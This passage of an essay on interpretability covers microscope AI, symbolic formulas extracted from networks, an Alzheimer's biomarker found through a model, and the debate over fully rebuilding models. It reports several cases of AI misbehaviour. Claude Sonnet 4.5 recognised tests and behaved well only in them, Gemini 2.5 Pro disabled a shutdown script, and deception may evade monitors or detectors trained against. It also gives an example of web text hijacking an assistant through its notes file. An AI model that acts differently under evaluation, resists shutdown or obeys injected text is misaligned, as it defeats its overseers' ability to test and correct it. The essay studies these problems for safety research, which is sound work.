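The four players' average score rose from 24% to 46%. Judging from the percentages, however, each test seems to have had only 12 puzzles for three of the players and 16 for the fourth. The fourth player's improvement would then amount to one extra puzzle. Schut and colleagues describe no comparison group, so practice or easier puzzles could explain some of the gains. A group that studied AlphaZero's moves in ordinary positions would also have been useful, because strong players already learn from chess programs that way. Without one, we can't tell how much the search inside the network added. The researchers call the study preliminary and a proof of concept.

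### From a network to a physics formula

In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) extracted knowledge from neural networks in a form people can use directly. They trained graph networks, which represent a system as objects joined by connections. One part of the network computes a "message" for each pair of connected objects, and another adds up the messages an object receives and predicts what will happen to it. This resembles mechanics, in which the forces on a planet add up to determine its acceleration.

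The researchers penalised large messages during training, so the network put its information into a few numbers. They then used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of inputs and outputs, on each part separately, which makes the search much easier. If each of two parts has a billion candidate formulas, there are 10¹⁸ combinations to try together, but only 2 billion formulas to try separately.

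On simulated particles with known forces, the method often recovered the correct law, including an inverse-square law like gravity's. Cranmer and colleagues then applied it to a problem with no known answer. In a simulation of the universe with 215,854 clumps of dark matter, called halos, they wanted to predict how dense the matter around each halo is. The extracted formula was

density = *C*₁ + *e* / (*C*₂ + *C*₃*M*),

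where *M* is the halo's own mass and each *C* is a constant fitted to the data. The quantity *e* is a sum over neighbouring halos, in which heavier and closer ones count for more. The formula's average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for one that scientists had designed by hand.

To compare the formula with the network, the researchers repeated the whole process without the densest 20% of cases and then tested both on those cases:

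| | Average error on training data | Average error on the densest cases |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Extracted formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula fitted the familiar data less well than the network but had a 37% lower error on the unfamiliar cases. By the standards used for rebuilt systems, it is a poor copy because it disagrees with the network on cases the network gets wrong, but that is an advantage for someone who wants to learn about dark matter. The data came from a simulation, so this test doesn't show how well the formula describes the real universe.

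### A possible blood test for Alzheimer's disease

In January 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire reported a medical finding in *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*. On its *Life Sciences* web page, Goodfire describes this as the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data).

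The company Prima Mente built the model, Pleiades, which has 7 billion parameters. It takes as input fragments of DNA that circulate in the blood, along with methylation, a chemical marking that helps control which genes are active. Prima Mente trained a classifier on top of it to detect Alzheimer's, using samples from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease.

Goodfire expected the classifier to rely on methylation, which earlier research had linked to Alzheimer's. But when its researchers applied a sparse autoencoder to the model's last layer, they found that nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance. All nine closely tracked the length of the DNA fragments. Other scientists had used fragment length to detect cancer, but nobody had studied it systematically for Alzheimer's.

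The researchers then built a much simpler classifier that doesn't use Pleiades. They started with 2,478 measurements of fragment length in different parts of the genome and kept the 11 most consistently useful. They tested the classifier on 25 people from a separate study and compared it with classifiers based on older kinds of evidence. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means the classifier ranks every patient above every healthy person.

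| Evidence used | Score on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

This result is promising but weakly validated. The intervals are wide and overlap, so the test doesn't show that fragment length works better than the other kinds of evidence. The final classifier did no better than guessing on Parkinson's disease (0.51), which suggests it doesn't simply detect any brain damage. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might reflect how the data were collected instead of the disease, and says tests on larger groups are under way.

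Goodfire presents interpretability here as a way to choose which hypotheses to test first. Researchers could have tried fragment length without Pleiades, but they had many other signals to choose from and more reason to expect methylation to matter.

### When the model has learned the wrong thing

An explanation can describe a model correctly and still be wrong about the world. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) makes this its main objection to using interpretability for science, and describes a mixed record. Sparse autoencoders have found features in protein models that match known biology, such as the sites where other molecules attach. In the single-cell models Geneformer and scGPT, the attention patterns mostly reflected which genes tend to be active together and didn't show which genes control which. If one gene switches on two others, those two will be active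 together, but blocking one of them won't affect the other.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' paths accurately. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to predict the force on each planet. Its force predictions were poor, and symbolic regression on them produced a nonsensical law of gravity that changed with the sample of solar systems. Kepler could predict orbits from their shape without knowing about gravity, so accurate predictions don't prove that a model has found the underlying law.

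Cranmer and colleagues did succeed, but with a network designed for the problem. It handled objects in pairs and added up the results, as Newton's mechanics does. It also needed further constraints. Without them, the true forces explained less than 4% of the variation in the graph network's messages. With the penalty on large messages, they explained at least 97% in six of the eight simulations. In the other two, which involved charged particles, the penalty failed, but restricting each message to two or three numbers worked.

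This supports Posner and colleagues' conclusion that developers have to encourage explanatory structure during training. Ordinary models may still contain something useful, however. *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026) reports extracting a compact, reusable algorithm for blood-cell development from one of the two single-cell models criticised above. A model may organise cells in a useful way even if it hasn't learned which genes control the process.

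In practice, researchers can treat what they find in a model as a hypothesis. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) argues for testing such hypotheses with new data or experiments, if possible without using the model. Goodfire's test on a separate group of people is a small example.

### Would insights be enough?

Another objection is that most people want AI to do things for them. A company that wants software written has little use for a list of insights about programming. Olah himself thinks microscopes are unlikely to compete with agents, and is more hopeful about other uses of interpretability, such as checking models for problems before release.

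Hubinger replies that it depends on the job. Microscope AI would not help with fine motor control, or with large numbers of small decisions that would be too expensive to leave to people. It could help with a few important decisions, such as how to run a company or which research to pursue, because a person would have time to consider each one. People could also use what they learn to build safer systems that do act. The Alzheimer's classifier is a modest example, since it could screen blood samples without anyone running Pleiades.

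A harder problem is that much of a model's knowledge may be too detailed for people to use. Google Translate's knowledge presumably includes a huge number of small facts about which words go together, and nobody could translate quickly by looking them up. Olah thinks that a network completely rewritten as readable code might still be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a major operating system.

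The most valuable knowledge may also be the least familiar. Olah expects models' concepts to become clearer as the models approach human ability, then stranger as they pass it. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar shift away from human concepts within a single network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but this fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers.

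The chess study partly answers the question, because the grandmasters seem to have learned from examples of concepts that nobody could name precisely. But they were among the best players in the world, and even after being taught, they chose AlphaZero's move less than half the time on average. Most fields also lack chess's quick, reliable way to tell whether a pupil has learned the right lesson.

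### One insight or every part

Microscope AI requires much less than rebuilding because one correct insight is valuable by itself. If fragment length turns out to be a reliable sign of Alzheimer's, doctors can use it even if nobody understands the rest of Pleiades. A rebuilt system needs all its parts, including thousands of small facts and exceptions that no one would think worth publishing. The written descriptions that Paulo and Belrose tested were too vague to replace one layer's feature detectors, but they could still give a scientist a useful idea, since the scientist can ignore the bad descriptions and test the rest.

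The safety benefit of microscope AI, however, comes from not deploying the model. A company that learns something from a model and also sells access to it faces the same risks as before, because a few insights about proteins or chess are almost no help in predicting how the rest of the model will behave.

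## Is full reconstruction a sensible goal for interpretability?

Full reconstruction is a reasonable long-term research goal, but developers shouldn't count on it to make today's most capable models safe. Nobody has come close to it with a useful language model, and a complete account of one would probably be enormous. Researchers disagree about how much effort it deserves, and two influential posts set out opposing views in December 2025.

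### The ambitious position

Leo Gao, one of the researchers behind OpenAI's weight-sparse models, argues for full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). One reason is that a model secretly working against its developers could pass the same tests as an honest one. Gao also compares interpretability to fixing a software bug. A programmer can add print statements, which show a few values on each run, or use a debugger, which often reveals several wrong assumptions at once.

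Gao's other reason is that future AI may be very different from current models. Developers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of telling whether it will work on a new kind of system. Without that knowledge, they are like someone who changes a program's settings until a fault disappears and has no idea when it will return.

Gao also argues that progress is measurable. Researchers can replace features with predictions based on written explanations, or test circuits with causal scrubbing, and see how much performance remains. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests, so researchers use weaker ones and can gradually make them harder. One drawback is that a paper passing a harder test may look no more impressive than an earlier paper that passed an easier one.

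As evidence of progress, Gao points to the circuit for the Mary-and-John sentences in GPT-2. The 2022 version had more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out the MLP layers. Circuits in the weight-sparse models handle tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, because OpenAI trained the new models to be readable. Gao next wants to build a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, which might help researchers learn how to build one at the level of GPT-2. Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible, but thinks the benefits would be large enough to justify trying.

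### The pragmatic position

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind used to have the same goal. Its leader, Neel Nanda, worked out how the small network described earlier adds on a circle. By 2025, according to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, Nanda thought the most ambitious vision was probably dead. The team now picks a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, finds a task on current models that can stand in for it, and tries the simplest methods first (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

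Their main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had dropped to 0%, but only because the model had got better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the activations linked to recognising a test. When they subtracted it, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. They did this with a very incomplete understanding of the model, and sparse autoencoders did not improve on this simple method.

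Sometimes researchers don't need to look inside the model. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The DeepMind team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the prompt said that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

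The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress mainly by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations. In hindsight, the researchers couldn't say what a given error meant for practical use. They had expected classifiers built on sparse features to handle unfamiliar data better, but this mostly turned out to be false. They now think people should judge ambitious work, too, by the tasks it helps with rather than by approximation error.

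That advice works for researchers who want tools for studying a model, but less well for reconstruction, because anyone who wants to run the rebuilt system needs to know how much worse it performs than the original.

### How each side replies

A common objection to the pragmatic position is that present problems may be a poor guide to future ones. One commenter cited the trick of writing the first few words of a model's answer to get it to reveal a secret. This works on current models partly because they don't check for it, and more capable models may. The DeepMind researchers acknowledge the danger, writing that a lie detector that only catches explicit admissions could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

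Partial tools can also lose their value when people rely on them. If developers keep retraining a model until an incomplete detector for deceptive reasoning finds nothing, they may end up with deceptive reasoning that the detector can't detect. One reader of Gao's post argued that deeper understanding could be more useful here, because developers could find and correct the cause of the problem.

Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) argues for research with no immediate use. Around 1600, glassmakers near Venice were making very useful spectacles. Galileo put similar glass in a telescope, pointed it at the sky for no practical reason and saw the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo was already working on the major scientific questions of his time, and Bau agreed that some questions deserve curiosity more than others. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) adds that if people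 judge interpretability only by how it scores against simpler methods, the work that survives may be whatever raises the score, whether or not it produces understanding.

The ambitious position has its own difficulty because "full understanding" is hard to define. Another reader of Gao's post pointed out that no one could hold all the details of a capable model in their head. Looking up the relevant details for each question doesn't solve this, because the person must also know that nothing elsewhere in the model would change the answer. The reader saw little reason to call the work ambitious if a well-supported but uncertain answer is good enough.

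The practical disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest. That reader wanted ambitious work to continue, and the DeepMind team calls such work "one bet among several". Much of the dispute is about how soon research needs to be useful. The team gives extra weight to work that would help if human-level AI arrived within two to five years, whereas one defender of ambitious research would count a direction as promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort.

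### Are neurons already readable?

Nick Cammarata, who worked on the curve circuits and is now at Goodfire, made a more hopeful argument in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). He believes that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. A famous neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, which seemed unrelated. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that both share. He also reports that architectural improvements made 99–100% of the neurons in the model's last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none before.

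If neurons are the right parts, people who want to rebuild a model won't need to train transcoders or decompose its weights first. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons in language models are sparse and predictable, and can be described concisely. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises a result in which removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model raised the loss by only 2.9%.

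That may be worse than it sounds. If the original loss was 2.0, it rose by about 0.06. In the small model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, a rise of 0.01 was equivalent to skipping the last 18% of training. Predicting when a neuron is active is also easier than running the model on those predictions, as Paulo and Belrose found with transcoder features.

Other researchers are unconvinced. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of ARC estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis. Even if it is right about individual neurons, it leaves open how long a description of the whole model would be.

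### The length of a full description

The description length of a system is the length of the shortest message from which someone could reproduce it exactly. Suppose a system answers 1,000 numbered yes/no questions. Picking out one question takes about 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

| How the system answers | A short description | Length |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to every even-numbered question | The rule | One line |
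| The same, with 10 exceptions that follow no pattern | The rule and the numbers of the exceptions | One line and about 100 bits |
| As 1,000 coin tosses came out | A list of all the answers | 1,000 bits |

In the second case, the rule alone gets 99% of the answers right. If there were a million questions and 10,000 exceptions, the rule would still fit on one line and be right 99% of the time, but listing the exceptions would take about 200,000 bits. So a short explanation can match most of a system's behaviour even when a complete one would be very long.

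A capable language model has to reproduce a huge number of dates, names and irregular spellings that no rule predicts, so any reconstruction that matches it must contain them too. The DeepMind team suspects that networks combine some clear structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, with a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. Interpretability research has made little progress on these rules of thumb.

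The tail may contain much of what separates a strong model from a weaker one. In an earlier forum dialogue, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one participant estimated that an explanation covering less than about 98% of GPT-4's performance, measured from a baseline model that uses only simple word statistics, would reduce it to the level of GPT-3.5. Another thought that ruling out a deceptive feature by listing every feature would require covering about 99.9%. Both figures are rough guesses. The second participant also argued that some of the missing performance could come from clumsy substitution, since replacing one part can disturb others that people have explained correctly.

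The best reply to the description-length argument is that a long description can still be readable, just as anyone can check an encyclopedia entry without memorising the whole encyclopedia. A rebuilt system could keep its facts in a database and use a much shorter program to look them up and reason with them. People would need to understand the program and the format of the entries, and could check the entries one by one. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, adds that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists are still trying to understand.

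This reply works well for facts but less well for rules of thumb. If thousands of rules each shift the score of the next word slightly, someone could read every rule and still not be able to predict the word without running the system. The amount of text is also a problem. If a large model had 30 million neurons and each needed a 50-word description, one person would need about 50 years of full-time work to read them all.

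### Whether a readable system could compete

A company is unlikely to switch to a readable model that costs far more to run than its competitors' models. Weight-sparse models currently need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary ones, and the DeepMind team saw no sign in 2025 that inherently interpretable models would become cheap enough for frontier use. Another objection is the Bitter Lesson, a historical argument that simple methods with more compute eventually beat systems built on human knowledge.

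Potts replies that understanding can improve ordinary models. For example, researchers studied how transformers represent word position and found better methods, which helped make much longer inputs possible. This is a good argument for interpretability, but improving ordinary models doesn't make a rebuilt one cheaper.

A stronger reply is that some rebuilt systems need less computation than the original. The program that MIPS extracted for binary addition needs only a few operations per digit, far fewer than a typical neural network. Similar savings are likely wherever a network has learned a simple procedure. For other tasks, a company might accept a small loss of performance to get a system it can inspect and repair, a loss that *Neural net / decision tree hybrids* calls an interpretability tax. A tax of 10% might be acceptable in medicine or banking, but a hundredfold increase in cost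 would rule out most uses.

### Understood parts that interact badly

People can understand every part of a system and still not foresee what the parts do together. Suppose one part of an AI assistant copies text from web pages into a file of notes, and another part carries out any line in the notes that starts with "User request". Both parts work exactly as described, but a stranger can control the assistant by putting a line that starts with those words on a web page.

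Checking every combination of parts soon becomes impractical, since a system with 10,000 parts has about 50 million pairs and 167 billion groups of three. A mathematician who replied to Gao's post raised the related possibility that researchers might find a good explanation for each small set of inputs but be unable to combine these explanations into one for the whole network.

Software engineers reduce unforeseen interactions by limiting which parts can exchange information. In a readable system, builders could see the connections and remove unnecessary ones. If something still went wrong, they could trace the cause and fix it, which is much harder in an ordinary network. Unforeseen interactions are therefore a reason to keep testing a rebuilt system, but they don't make it worse than the original. Removing connections may also remove abilities, however. And when a model uses tools or talks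 to people over many steps, some of the complexity is outside the model, so rebuilding the model doesn't help with that part.

### Replacing one part at a time

Some proposals aim for less than full reconstruction. One, from 2021, would rebuild a trained network gradually:

1. Describe what the network's parts do, using automated tools where possible.
2. Replace a part with code that follows its description, or with a small model trained to imitate a person following it.
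3. Retrain the network around the new part to recover lost performance.
4. Repeat with other parts, leaving any that nobody can explain but that seem harmless.

A final step would be to train a single network that imitates the assembled system but takes less compute to run. That network would again be hard to read, but people could compare it with the readable version on any input.

Replacing some of a network's parts and retraining the rest would give people confidence in what the new parts do, at least on inputs like those used to train and test them. It wouldn't explain the parts that remain. Retraining also makes a good result harder to interpret. Suppose a part distinguishes Canadian French from European French, but researchers describe it only as detecting French. If they replace it with a part built from that description, the remaining layers could learn to make the distinction. Performance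 would recover even though the description was incomplete. As a control, researchers could delete the part, retrain for the same time and see whether the network recovers just as well. If it does, the new part isn't contributing anything.

Builders also have to choose how large the parts should be. A part that only checks whether two inputs are both active is easy to replace, but people learn little about the model's behaviour by replacing it. They would learn much more from replacing a part that plans an answer, but they may not be able to write a substitute. *Neural net / decision tree hybrids* suggests modules of about 50,000 parameters, the size of the handmade curve circuit, with limited communication between them. A trillion-parameter model would need 20 million such modules. ARC could not fully explain even a 432-parameter network in AlgZoo, so many of these modules could be much harder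 to understand than the curve circuit, which is highly repetitive.

### Limiting the part that nobody understands

Another option is to keep an unexplained remainder and limit its influence. The DeepMind team is open to strategies that ignore or bound the messy rules of thumb. Suppose the understood part of a model gives "refuse" a score of 8 and "comply" a score of 3. If the remainder can change each score by at most 2, the model will still refuse, because the scores can get no closer than 6 to 5. If it can change each by 3, "refuse" could fall to 5 and "comply" rise to 6, and the model might comply.

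A limit like this gives a guarantee only where the understood part has a large enough lead, and many of the difficult cases may be too close. Keeping the limit low could also reduce performance, because the remainder contains much of what the model has learned.

People could also rebuild only the parts that affect safety. Besides the narrow bridged models mentioned earlier, Leo Gao suggests making only part of a network sparse and training it so that a chosen behaviour happens there. If this worked, people could see, for example, how the model decides whether to refuse a certain kind of request. But they would also need evidence that the rest of the model can't produce dangerous behaviour. Such evidence is hard to get because abilities such as planning are useful for both harmless and harmful tasks.

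*Neural net / decision tree hybrids* also raises the possibility of leaving the model unexplained but never letting it act directly. The model would write programs, and people would run only those they fully understood. This resembles Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, with human understanding in place of formal proof. It protects people only as far as they can spot harmful programs, and it excludes any task that needs a program too complicated for people to understand.

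### Would stronger AI help?

AI could do much of the work. Agents already write the neuron descriptions that Tigges and colleagues use, and they could describe 30 million neurons far faster than people could read the descriptions. Agents could also write replacement parts, run the retraining and search for inputs on which the rebuilt system fails.

But progress in AI also makes full reconstruction harder. A stronger model has probably learned more facts and rules of thumb, and may use concepts that people don't have. It also works on longer tasks with more tools. If interpretability improves more slowly than the models do, the unexplained share will grow even as researchers explain more each year.

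Delegating the work also changes what "understood" means. If one AI system writes the description of another and a third checks it, people may trust the rebuilt system because of the checks, without understanding it themselves. This could be reasonable if the checks are strong, such as proofs or tests that compare each substitute with deleting the part. It would be much riskier if the checks relied on another model's opinion, since that model might make the same mistakes or be trying to deceive people.

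Researchers could start with an older model instead of the newest one. They could use today's strongest systems to try to rebuild GPT-2, which hasn't changed since 2019, and measure how much of its performance survives when every part has been replaced. They could then move to a larger model only if the result is good. Most companies would have little use for a readable GPT-2, but the attempt would help show whether reconstruction has been difficult mainly because of a shortage of labour or because even a small language model has no description that people can use.
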